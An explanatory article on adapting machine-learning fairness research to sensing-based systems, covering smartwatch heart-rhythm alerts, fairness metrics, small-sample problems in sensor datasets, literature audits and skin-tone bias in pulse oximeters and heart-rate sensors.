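# Fairness in Ubiquitous Computing: Adapting Fairness Research to Sensing-Based Systems

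## What are sensing-based systems, and what does fairness research offer them?

Ubiquitous computing is computing built into everyday objects and places, such as watches, phones, cars and the rooms of a house. Much of it relies on sensing-based systems, which record signals from people and infer something about them, such as what they are doing, how well they slept or whether they are ill, usually with a machine-learning model. Fairness research is the part of machine learning that studies whether a model's outputs or mistakes fall unequally on different people, and how to reduce that inequality. It developed around records of loans, incomes and criminal convictions, and the work of adapting it to sensors is recent and unfinished.

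### From a pulse to a warning

A smartwatch that warns of an irregular heartbeat illustrates the parts of a sensing-based system. The warning is for possible atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers of the heart beat out of rhythm. This condition is a leading cause of stroke, and many people with it feel no symptoms. Apple (2020) explains that the Apple Watch uses photoplethysmography (PPG), in which green lights on the back of the watch shine into the wrist and light-sensitive diodes measure how much light returns. Blood absorbs green light, so slightly less returns with each pulse. The sensor records only these changes in brightness, and anything the watch reports about the heart is inferred from them.

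The software reads the line in windows, short stretches that the model treats as single examples. In *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025), each window lasts one minute and is taken every two hours, but only if the wearer is still enough for a clean signal. The peaks of the pulse wave line up closely with the electrical spikes of the heartbeat, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, so the software can turn each window into a list of the times between beats.

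The watch then follows a routine that Dang, Spathis and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centred artificial intelligence for mobile health sensing*, find across the whole field: clean and segment the stream, extract features, and fit a model. Features are numbers that summarize a segment. A designer can choose them by hand (how widely the intervals between heartbeats vary, for instance), or the model can learn them from many recordings. The version of Apple's software that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2021 learns them with a convolutional neural network, which learns small patterns and slides them along the signal to look for matches. Apple developed it using more than three million pulse recordings from over 2,500 people, according to Innolitics' *IRNF App*, a reprint of the regulator's summary.

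The model classifies each window as "irregular" or "not irregular". After an irregular window, the watch samples more often, though no more than once every 15 minutes, and it alerts the wearer if five of six consecutive windows look irregular within 48 hours. Two regular windows before that point reset the count. Johnson and colleagues calculate that unbroken fibrillation would have to last at least an hour and a quarter to trigger an alert. They add that Apple has not published the details of later versions. The schedule may have changed, since Apple (2026) describes new watches that measure heartbeat variability as often as every five minutes.

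The American College of Cardiology reminds clinicians that an alert is not a diagnosis and that the patient still needs an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the Apple Heart Study, which enrolled 419,297 watch owners, about 0.5% received an alert, and the study offered them an ECG patch to wear for a week. Only about a fifth of them returned one. A third of the returned patches showed fibrillation, but the condition comes and goes, so the other alerts were not necessarily false. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that when an alert arrived while the patch was on, the ECG confirmed it 84% of the time.

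Every stage of this chain misses some people. Someone who seldom sits still gives the watch fewer usable windows, and someone whose episodes last forty minutes may never get an alert. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) reports that in a German pilot trial with 155 stroke patients, detection varied largely with the length of the episode and with how long patients kept the watch on, and was better in those who charged it less often. This becomes a fairness problem when the people missed are concentrated in one group.

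### Where the idea came from

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, set out the goals of ubiquitous computing in a 1991 *Scientific American* article. He imagined computers so numerous and well fitted to their surroundings that people would stop noticing them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Designing Fair Ubiquitous Computing Systems*, date the field's awareness of fairness to the 1990s, though little research followed for a long time.

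*(Un)fair devices* (Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults in the United States use a wearable to track health or fitness, and Johnson and colleagues estimate that half a billion smartwatches with pulse sensors are in use worldwide. Apple (2026) describes a current model that counts steps, tracks sleep, detects falls and listens for sirens or a crying baby. Phones also record location and motion. Researchers have used such data to estimate depression, mental workload and students' grades. Ambient sensors, which sit in a room rather than on a body, include microphones, thermal cameras, radar and WiFi receivers that register how a moving person disturbs the radio signal. The windows of data in these systems differ from those in the heart example (one might be a cough cut out of a long audio recording, or one trip cut out of a day of GPS positions),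 but the sequence from signal to action is much the same.

### Groups, base rates and errors

A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, that raises concerns about unequal treatment. Yfantidou and colleagues also count language, employment status, weight and height. Weight and height are relevant to devices that measure the body, though they would be unusual in a list for bank loans.

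The base rate of a condition is the share of a group that truly has it, and it can differ between groups. For atrial fibrillation, it is about 1% in the general population and 10 to 20% among people aged 80 or older, according to *Screening and Risk Analysis of Atrial Fibrillation After Radiotherapy for Breast Cancer*.

To speak of errors at all, one needs a ground truth, here the reading of an ECG. Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, spell out the four possible results. A true positive is a detection that the ECG confirms, and a false positive is a detection in someone whose rhythm the ECG shows to be normal. A false negative is a case of fibrillation that the watch takes for a normal rhythm. A true negative is a normal rhythm on both. Two rates follow:

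true positive rate = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

Doctors call the true positive rate sensitivity, and the false positive rate is 1 minus specificity. In the trial behind the 2021 clearance, participants wore a watch and an ECG patch together for up to 13 days. The main analysis covered 432 of the 573 participants. The patch detected fibrillation in 140 of them, and the watch alerted 124 of those, a true positive rate of 88.6%. The watch also alerted two of the 292 participants without fibrillation, a false positive rate of 0.7%.

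These rates depend on the device, who wore it, how they wore it, and whether the analyst counted people, episodes or windows. Barrera and colleagues pooled 26 studies and found a sensitivity of 95%, but many of those studies recruited hospital patients, and many tested ECG recordings that the wearer makes on purpose. Johnson and colleagues cite a large study of Fitbit owners in which only 67.6% of the people whose patch showed fibrillation had an alert at the time.

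### The measures

Most fairness measures require a rate of this kind to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups, which is called group fairness. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means a positive prediction, such as an alert, Y = 1 means the person truly has the condition, and A is the person's group. The vertical bar means "among people for whom".

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

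P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

A phone app satisfies demographic parity if it invites the same share of men and of women to a sleep program. The formula does not include Y, which here is whether a person actually sleeps badly. If the watch had the trial's error rates for everybody, it would alert about 1.6% of a population with a base rate of 1%, and 13.9% of an older population with a base rate of 15%. This gap violates demographic parity, and it comes entirely from the difference in disease prevalence.

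The disparate impact ratio expresses the same comparison as one number:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

A value of 1 means parity; the two populations just described give 0.11. Under hiring guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is evidence of adverse impact, and fairness researchers often use the same threshold. If a fatigue sensor cleared 60% of older drivers for a shift and 80% of younger ones, the ratio would be 0.75, which is below the threshold. This test only works when a positive prediction is something people want. For a sensor that flags drivers as unfit, a ratio well above 1 would indicate the problem.

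Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro brought the truth back in with equal opportunity, which they proposed in 2016. It requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

A radar in a care home meets equal opportunity if it detects the same share of falls from wheelchairs as of falls by people on foot. An overall detection rate can hide a gap between groups. As an invented example, if the 140 people with fibrillation in the watch trial had been 70 men and 70 women, the watch might have detected it in 66 of the men and 58 of the women. The total would still be 124 and the overall rate 88.6%, but the rate would be 94% for men and 83% for women. For models of depression, Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing false negative rates between groups. Equal false negative rates are equivalent to equal opportunity, because the false negative rate is 1 minus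 the true positive rate.

Equalized odds, from the same 2016 paper, adds the false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

A microphone that monitors coughing meets this fairness criterion if it detects the same share of real coughs in children as in adults, and mistakes children's other noises for coughs no more often than adults'. Checking this requires enough errors to compare between groups. The watch trial had only two false alerts among 292 people, so it could hardly have shown a difference between any two groups, even if one existed.

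Individual fairness does without groups. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in a 2012 paper called *Fairness Through Awareness*, required that people who are similar for the task receive similar outputs:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are two people, M(x) is the model's output for the first (strictly, the probability it assigns to each possible output), D measures how far apart two outputs are, and d measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the task. For example, two wearers who slept equally well should get nearly the same sleep score, whatever their age or sex. The inequality doesn't specify how to choose d, which is the hard part when only sensor data is available.

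### Three places to intervene

Once a measure shows a gap, engineers can try to shrink it. Yfantidou and colleagues follow the usual practice of sorting bias mitigation methods into three families by when they are applied.

Pre-processing changes the data before training. A team might give more weight to windows from a group with few participants, repeat those windows, generate artificial ones or correct doubtful labels. The model and its training method stay the same, so pre-processing is easy to combine with other methods. Its use for sensor data is limited because copying windows from the few older participants adds more windows but no new people.

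In-processing changes the training itself. A model normally learns by minimizing its prediction error. The engineer can add a penalty for unfairness, so that training minimizes

prediction error + λ × |TPR(a) − TPR(b)|

where TPR is a group's true positive rate and λ sets how much accuracy the engineer will give up for a smaller gap. (A rate moves in jumps as single predictions flip, so in practice a smooth approximation stands in for it.) Another variant trains a second network to guess the sensitive attribute from the first network's internal representation, and penalizes the first whenever the second succeeds. These methods need access to the model's training and, in their standard form, a record of each training participant's group.

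Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model. For members of a group whose cases it tends to miss, the watch could alert after four irregular windows instead of five. This works on a finished product, but the device needs a record of who belongs to the group, and the lower threshold produces more false alerts as well as more detections. Yfantidou and colleagues report from the general literature that post-processing commonly gives poorer results than the other two approaches. They also report an objection on principle, that it deliberately worsens accuracy for some people to compensate others.

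All three families start from existing data, but a sensing system can also be adjusted earlier, before there is any data to reweight. Melanin absorbs green light strongly, so a sensor that uses green light can get a weaker signal from darker skin. Apple says its watch compensates by changing the strength of the light, the sensitivity of the diodes and the sampling rate. The company's tests on 1,124 people found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity across skin tones, though fewer than 60 of them had skin in the darkest category.

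### Poor service and denied resources

An unfair system can do harm by working badly for some people. For example, a watch may miss their fibrillation, a step counter may undercount their steps, or a voice assistant may fail to recognize their speech. Practitioners call this a quality-of-service harm, and comparing error rates between groups is the natural way to look for it. An allocation harm occurs when a system's output helps decide who gets a scarce resource, such as a job, a loan or a hospital bed, and some people go without. To detect this kind of harm, the comparison must also include who received the resource.

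A heart monitoring alert serves the wearer, but it also takes up ECG patches and the time of people trained to read them. Johnson and colleagues calculate that if all the world's watches sent alerts at the rate seen in the large studies, and each alert led to a week of monitoring, there would be 31 million days of recordings. Stroke patients, 15 to 24% of whom have fibrillation, often get less monitoring than guidelines recommend. They argue that the monitoring would probably do more good for these patients, although they also suggest that AI could read the recordings and ease the shortage. The patients who lose out may not own a watch, so comparing error rates among watch owners would not reveal the problem.

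One harm can also lead to the other. Yfantidou and colleagues note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, biased readings from pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, delayed the recognition of dangerously low oxygen, and therefore treatment, in Black and Hispanic patients.

### Whose needs count, and who is asked

The formulas can be applied only after someone has chosen A, Y and Ŷ, and an analyst can compare only the groups that were recorded. Human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use and live with technology, deals with these choices. Its researchers interview people, observe devices in use and involve those affected in the design. Zhang and colleagues make this the first step in their framework. They say that before collecting data, a team should establish who will use the system and whom its outputs will affect, and that it should later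 ask those people to comment on the results. They point to disabled people as a group the field has overlooked, and to sexual orientation as an attribute that matters when a system models mental health.

The choice of Y is not neutral either. Equal true positive rates for atrial fibrillation are valuable to the extent that detection helps, and Uhe says that nobody yet knows how much fibrillation matters for preventing a further stroke. Johnson and colleagues observe that many of the people watches identify are too young to benefit from blood thinners. Wearers and patients should judge how much an early warning is worth given the worry and appointments it brings, and a 35-year-old may well judge differently from an 80-year-old.

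Asking only people who already buy the devices would skew the answers. Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2023) warn in *FairComp*, a proposal for a workshop on fairness in ubiquitous computing, that sensing technologies tend to carry the assumptions of the Western, educated and wealthy societies that develop them. Other people come within range of a sensor without choosing to. For example, Apple has announced a watch function that shows the wearer the last 15 seconds of a conversation as text and sounds a chime to alert people nearby. Those people have a stake in how the function behaves, but they will not appear as users in evaluation data.

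## How do sensor data differ from the data fairness methods were built on, and how often is fairness checked?

Researchers tested most of the measures and repairs described above on a handful of tables of data. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found that 77% of publications used UCI Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About half used COMPAS, which contains records on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and 30% used German Credit, which contains details of loan applicants.

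*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) attributes the popularity of these tables to a few influential early papers, which gave later researchers a reason to use them too. The tables are also convenient because they have columns for sensitive attributes such as sex, a yes-or-no outcome, and base rates that differ between groups. A sensing dataset usually lacks at least one of these properties.

The tabular datasets also have problems. *Retiring Adult* (2021) showed that fairness findings on the Adult data change when the income threshold changes, and that $50,000 is a rather extreme choice. Sensing research has the same problem, since someone has to choose the questionnaire score above which a participant counts as depressed.

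### Thousands of windows from a dozen people

The Adult dataset has 48,842 records and German Credit has 1,000, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), and each record is a different person. *WHAR Datasets* (Burzer, King and colleagues, 2025) lists nine widely used datasets for recognizing activities from wearables, with 4 to 36 participants each. Counting windows instead of participants makes such datasets look much larger. Khayami, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used the sensor datasets in the table below to study smartwatches and age in *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults*.

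| Dataset | People | Examples | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 48,842 | 48,842 | income above $50,000, yes or no |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 1,000 | good or bad credit risk |
| WISDM (students) | 46 | 6,230 | four activities |
| RealWorld (younger adults) | 14 | 8,900 | five activities |
| MyMove (older adults) | 13 | 17,160 | five activities |
| UK Biobank | about 103,000 | about 1 billion | nothing (no activity labels) |

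The 13 older adults in MyMove wore a watch for a week, which gave an average of 1,320 ten-second windows each. These are not 17,160 independent pieces of evidence, because a person's walk in the morning resembles the same person's walk in the afternoon. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

effective sample size = N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of people, m is the number of windows per person, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly one person's windows resemble each other. If ρ were only 0.1 (an assumed value), the 17,160 windows would provide about as much information as 129 independent ones. Recording the same 13 people for another month would hardly help, because at that ρ the equivalent number of independent windows cannot exceed 130.

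Error rates are hard to compare between groups when many sensor windows come from only a few people. These comparisons are noisy even with tabular data. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) found that gaps estimated from small labeled samples were often two or three times the true gap. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that uncertainty in small test groups is often too high to call a model fair or unfair. Suppose a watch has one chance to detect a fall in each of seven men and seven women, and its true detection rate is 90% for both groups. The measured gap could easily be 30 percentage points in either direction. If each group instead supplied 10,000 windows, an analyst who treated them as independent would calculate a margin of error below one point and take almost any gap to be real.

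Having several recordings of each person also makes the usual way of testing a model, on examples set aside at random, misleading. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives a hypothetical case with ten recordings from each of four people, two of whom have Parkinson's disease. The healthy two walk at 1 and 0.4 meters per second, and the patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If the tester sets aside single recordings, the model has trained on nine others from the same person at the same speed, so it identifies the person and scores 100%. If the tester sets aside whole people, the model mistakes the slow healthy walker for a patient and the fast patient for a healthy person, and accuracy drops to about 50%.

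Overlapping windows make the leak worse because neighboring windows are near copies, as *From Biosignals to Bedside* points out. Keeping each person's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set fixes this, and Burzer and colleagues built that split into their software. The mistake is especially misleading when measuring fairness. If a dataset with two older participants is split by window, a model can score very well for "older adults" just by recognizing those two people.

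Some sensing datasets are now large. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) describes a model pretrained on data from 5.02 million people, and *OpenMHC* (2026) released 2.8 million daily records from 11,894 participants. Both datasets are demographically skewed, with women and White people overrepresented in the first and men in the second. Most of this data also lacks labels. Calculating an error rate requires ground truth, so the number of people with labels limits a fairness check. In the first dataset, only 13,985 people were included in the data for health prediction tasks.

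### Signals that nobody can read

Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a person's skin tone is fairly easy to see in a photograph but much harder to tell from pulse oximeter readings. An auditor can therefore ask people to label a collection of portraits years later, but cannot do the same with wrist accelerometer traces. If the team that collected the sensor data did not ask participants for demographic details, later researchers cannot compare groups, give more weight to one of them or set a separate threshold for it.

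Teams that collect sensor data often did not ask participants for demographic information, or did not keep the answers. Fewer than 7% of the physiological datasets on PhysioNet, a public archive, included all four of age, sex, race and ethnicity, according to a count cited in *Evaluating Diversity in Open Photoplethysmography Datasets*.

The outputs differ too. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are both defined in terms of a positive prediction, Ŷ = 1, but a model that tells sitting from standing, walking, running and lying has no positive outcome, and a model that estimates breathing rate outputs a number. In the first version of their review, Yfantidou and colleagues found that 47% of the papers that checked for bias had outputs of these kinds. An analyst can turn five activities into five yes-or-no questions, but then has five gaps to report, which may differ widely. Khayami and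 colleagues measured F1, a score that combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are right. On older adults, the model with the smallest overall age gap scored 81% for sitting and 13% for lying down.

Finally, unlike a fixed table of data, a watch keeps recording as its wearer ages, changes medication or installs an update. Zhang and colleagues describe a fitness app that receives data irregularly from some of its users. Its advice to them may be based on outdated information about their health. A fairness check before release would miss this because it covers only the people, devices and software at that time. Weights that balanced the groups in the training data can also become wrong when different people start buying the device.

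### About one paper in twenty

Yfantidou and colleagues also reviewed how often researchers check for fairness in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Interactive, Mobile, Wearable and Ubiquitous Technologies* (IMWUT), a leading journal in the field. *Beyond Accuracy* covered 2018 to 2022, and its 2026 revision, *(Un)fair devices*, extends the review to 2025.

They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for a device word (mobile, wearable, smartwatch, smartphone or track). The paper also had to contain, anywhere in the text, a machine-learning term and a word connected with fairness, such as "bias", "equal" or "ethics". They then read the results and kept only papers that measured performance across a sensitive attribute. In the revision they screened 957 papers and kept 89, about 5% of everything the journal published in those years. The first version, which covered three fewer years, had kept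 49 of 523, also about 5% of the journal's papers. They made the same count for 2022 at the conferences MobiCom, MobiSys and SenSys and in IEEE venues, and got between 0 and 10%.

A paper could qualify for inclusion just by reporting its accuracy separately for men and women. None of the 49 papers in the first version used a fairness measure such as equalized odds, and more than a quarter ran no test of statistical significance. Nearly nine in ten looked at gender or age, and two looked at race.

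The same team repeated the exercise for MobileHCI, a conference on how people interact with mobile devices. *The State of Algorithmic Fairness in Mobile Human-Computer Interaction* (Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) started from the 261 papers published there between 2017 and 2022, screened 90 and kept 14, again 5%. None of the 14 used a fairness measure or tried to reduce a bias. Half were exploratory analyses that may not have involved a learned model, so the share that checked a model is probably even lower. The papers also relied mostly on usage logs and questionnaires, which makes the result less informative about sensors.

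### Who takes part

Women are well represented in the IMWUT papers that checked for bias. In the first version of the review, 42 of the 49 papers reported gender, and their samples averaged 136 people, 71 of them women. Only 20 reported age, and the average age was 31. Of the 42 papers with a known country, 36 had participants from the United States, and only three recruited anyone from outside the authors' own countries. About one paper in ten reported race, and in the 2026 revision 89% of the participants in those papers were White.

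The education figure is less reliable. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that 92 of 144 participants were college-educated and gives this as 80%, though it is 64%, and the MobileHCI audit has the same two numbers. That audit found more variety in nationality, with US participants in 5 of its 14 papers, but none of the 14 mentioned race.

All of these figures come from papers that looked for bias. By contrast, Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues (2026), in *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies*, collected 186 studies that compared consumer wearables' pulse-based measurements with a reference instrument, using no fairness terms in their search. The median study had 30 participants. Sex and age were each reported in 96% of the studies, body mass index in 54% and skin tone in 19%. The share of studies reporting skin tone rose from 4% in 2019 to 38% in 2025, although the 2025 figure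 is 5 studies out of 13.

The typical study in this collection had no participants over 65 and none with either of the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how skin burns and tans. Older adults made up a fifth of all participants, but 97% of them were in studies of patients, so healthy older people were almost absent. Schipper and colleagues estimated these shares from reported averages and suspect the true shares are lower.

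### Laboratory and field studies

A model is most likely to work well in controlled settings, where people sit still in a well-lit room with a correctly fitted device. Among the studies that checked for bias in the 2026 revision of the IMWUT review, 30% of laboratory studies found none, compared with 5% of field studies. Yfantidou and colleagues conclude that controlled settings may conceal biases that appear once people use a system in daily life.

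That is plausible, but the numbers only weakly support it. The first version had almost the same result and included about 19 field-study papers, so 0.5 in 10 was a single paper. Laboratory and field studies also differ in what they measure and how many people they recruit. At MobileHCI the difference went the other way, with bias in one of three laboratory studies and two of nine field studies. Both reviews count any difference the original researchers reported as a "bias", and with samples this small, some of those differences will be due to chance.

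### What a keyword search can miss

The 5% figure could be wrong in either direction. The search probably covers ambient sensors less well than phones and watches, because the abstract of a study of a ceiling radar or thermal camera might contain none of the five device words. To test the search, Yfantidou and colleagues read all 56 papers in one issue of the journal. Seven qualified, and the search had found them all. This is reassuring, but a search that misses as many as a third of the relevant papers could still find all seven by luck.

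The 5% is a share of all IMWUT papers, including those with no model to check. Among the papers that the search returned, the share is 9%, and in the issue that the team read by hand, one paper in eight qualified. By any of these counts, most researchers who build sensing models don't report whether their models work equally well for different groups.

### Can robustness tests stand in?

Researchers in this field do test their systems in other ways, such as trying different phones, moving the sensor, adding background noise or taking the device out of the laboratory. Two-thirds of the papers in the 2026 revision reported such tests. In the first version, 44% of all the papers that the search returned did. Yfantidou and colleagues suggest treating these as tests of an alternative notion of fairness, in which a system should work equally well under different conditions.

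This is partly right. A cheap phone or a noisy home can make a sensor fail for any user, and testing for such failures doesn't require demographic records. Testing may also indirectly protect people with less money, who tend to own cheaper phones. But a test on five phones carried by twenty students doesn't show how well the system works for 75-year-olds.

The most direct evidence comes from Khayami and colleagues, who trained six neural network designs and tested each on people it had not seen, a common robustness test. The designs' F1 scores ranged from 75.8% to 81.5% on younger adults and from 34.4% to 57.1% on older adults. The ranking on younger adults did not predict the ranking on older adults, and the best designs differed between the two groups. The models also did consistently worse on older adults when the team trained them on a third dataset and tested them on both groups.

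The gap could also come from how the data were collected. The younger adults followed a researcher's script outdoors, while the older ones went about their ordinary lives, sitting or standing in 87% of the windows. One participant in the younger adults' dataset was 62, and that person's scores broadly followed the older group's pattern, though they averaged about 21 points higher. Khayami and colleagues take this as a sign that age accounts for part of the gap, but one person cannot show how much. Whatever the causes, a team that had tested only on new younger people would have seen steady progress and missed the gap.

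## Why do sensors measure some people less accurately than others?

A gap like the one Khayami and colleagues found between younger and older adults can arise partly in the sensor, before any model processes the data. The signal may be too weak to use, or missing because nobody was wearing the device. It may contain a consistent, correctable error, or it may be sound but unlike the recordings the model was trained on. These problems need different fixes, and error rates alone are not enough to tell them apart.

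### Light in the skin

Only a small part of the light that returns to a pulse sensor varies with the heartbeat. Engineers call this part AC and the steady remainder DC, by analogy with alternating and direct current. The larger AC is relative to DC, the easier the pulse is to detect.

Melanin lies in the outermost layer of the skin, above the blood vessels, so the light from a watch passes through it twice. According to *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring*, melanin absorbs a hundred to a thousand times as much light as the tissue below, and its absorption falls steadily from ultraviolet through green to red.

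Body fat may matter more than skin tone. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) describes computer simulations in which the AC/DC ratio fell by up to 15% between the lightest and darkest skin types, and by over 60% between people of normal weight and people with severe obesity. Heavier people have thicker skin with fewer capillaries, and the artery lies deeper. Age also has an effect, because older people's arteries are stiffer and expand less with each beat.

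A watch's fit also changes the signal. A loose watch slides over the skin and lets in outside light, while a very tight one squeezes blood out of the vessels it measures. *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) collected manufacturers' statements about such problems. Apple warned that a small percentage of users may get no heart rate reading. Garmin said that its sensor may have to work harder on darker skin, which can use slightly more battery power. A watch could therefore be equally accurate for everyone but need charging sooner for people with darker skin.

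### Why oxygen readings run high on dark skin

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip. Oxygen-poor blood absorbs more red light than oxygen-rich blood does, and for infrared the order is reversed. The device compares the two:

R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

The oximeter then converts R into oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen, using a curve that the manufacturer fitted to data from volunteers. A common textbook approximation of this curve is saturation ≈ 110 − 25R.

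Dividing AC by DC fully removes the effect of melanin only if each light has a single wavelength, because melanin then dims both by the same factor. But an LED emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter red wavelengths more than the longer ones. The red light that reaches the blood is therefore shifted slightly toward longer wavelengths, which oxygen-poor blood absorbs less. This makes R too low and the oxygen reading too high. If pigment lowered R by 5%, the textbook formula would give a reading of 98.1% for a true saturation of 97.5% and 81.5% for a true saturation of 80%, so the error grows as the patient's oxygen level falls.

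Experiments support this account. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that in live pigs, pigment made red-light absorption less sensitive to changes in oxygen. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a simulation in which the width of the light source's spectrum affected the size of the bias. The most direct test is a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. It compared ordinary LED oximeters with a prototype that used lasers, which emit light close to a single wavelength. As oxygen fell, the LED devices read progressively higher on dark skin than on light skin, while the laser device showed almost no difference.

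### Small errors, many missed cases

Researchers reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in dark-skinned volunteers, but the problem became widely known through a 2020 study by Michael Sjoding and colleagues, who compared paired oximeter readings and arterial blood tests from hospital records. Among patients whose oximeter showed 92 to 96%, the blood test found a saturation below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients, as summarized in *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians. Doctors call this occult hypoxemia, low blood oxygen that the oximeter fails to show. A later study of 1,061 hospitalized children, *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, found it in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from White children.

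*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* criticizes Sjoding and colleagues, and nearly all recent studies, for pooling devices from different manufacturers and drawing conclusions about pulse oximetry in general. This is a fair objection to the estimated size of the bias, but it is less persuasive against the bias's existence, because 17 of the 18 retrospective studies in *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a 2024 systematic review, found some inaccuracy related to ethnicity, and the exception had only 194 patients.

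The other weakness of these studies is that ethnicity is a poor stand-in for skin tone. In one study of COVID-19 patients with oxygen saturations of 85 to 89%, oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 5.8% in Asian patients, 3.9% in Black patients and 2.4% in White patients. If melanin were the only cause, we would expect the largest error in Black patients.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, dealt with both problems. They tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients for use at home, and analyzed each model separately. The 903 participants were on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, where staff were already taking arterial blood samples. Instead of recording race, the team measured skin color on the back of the hand with a handheld instrument and calculated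 the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is lightness, b* is yellowness, and a higher angle means lighter skin. The comparisons below are between a typical patient with dark skin (−44°) and one with light skin (46°).

At the same true oxygen level, the devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin, but this had a much larger effect on whether low oxygen was detected. The NHS told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in 1.2 to 26.9% of cases on light skin and 7.6 to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the model. For any one model, the rate on dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate on light skin.

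Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 9% of readings will exceed 94% if the average reading is correct, but 37% will if it is 1.5 points too high. Many of the readings that matter are close to the 94% threshold, so a small shift moves a lot of them across it.

The same shift reduces false alarms. Martin and colleagues found lower false positive rates on darker skin, and they reject the view that oximeters work worse on dark skin in every respect. But the device's ability to separate low from adequate oxygen, across all possible thresholds, tended to be lower on darker skin. A pure shift would not affect this ability, so subtracting a point or so from the reading would probably not remove the whole gap.

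The study also shows how a standard accuracy score can hide a disparity. The usual score for oximeters, which the international standard relies on, combines average error with random scatter. The scatter was so large that the score showed no consistent pattern by skin tone.

These results may not apply to people at home, because critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can worsen the effect of skin tone. The miss rates are also based on a minority of the data, since only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or less.

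### Conflicting results for heart rate

Dark skin should affect heart rate readings less than blood oxygen readings. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, suggest that this is because software finds the heart rate by locating the wave's peaks and does not depend on their exact height. A wave at half strength still peaks at the same moments, so dark skin should cause few errors until the signal becomes so weak that the software misses the peaks or confuses them with movement.

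The results are mixed, but most fit that expectation. Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, tested one Fitbit model against a chest strap that detects the heart's electrical signal. The table compares four studies, with errors in beats per minute (bpm) or as a percentage of the true heart rate.

| Study | People | Devices | Conditions | Heart rate error and skin tone |
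|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent and colleagues | 53 | six | rest, walking, typing | no overall difference; effect varied by device |
| Hung and colleagues | 25 | Fitbit Charge 5 | rest, cycling | no difference at rest; in hard exercise, 3.5 bpm on light skin and 16.5 on dark |
| Mulholland and colleagues | 28 | Apple and Garmin watches, SlateSafety armband | rest, cycling | none for the watches; about 1 bpm for the armband |
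| Kostrna and colleagues | 58 | Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Garmin watches | rest, cycling | 4.5% in the darkest group, under 3% in the others |

Bent and colleagues' finding that accuracy did not differ by skin type is weaker than it looks, because they had about nine people per skin type and an average error at rest of 9.5 bpm, which could hide a moderate gap. Critics objected to the sample size and to the use of the Fitzpatrick scale. In *Reply*, Bent, Enache and colleagues (2021) answered that they had chosen the sample size to test whether darker skin lowers accuracy, but they acknowledged that visual skin tone scales are imperfect.

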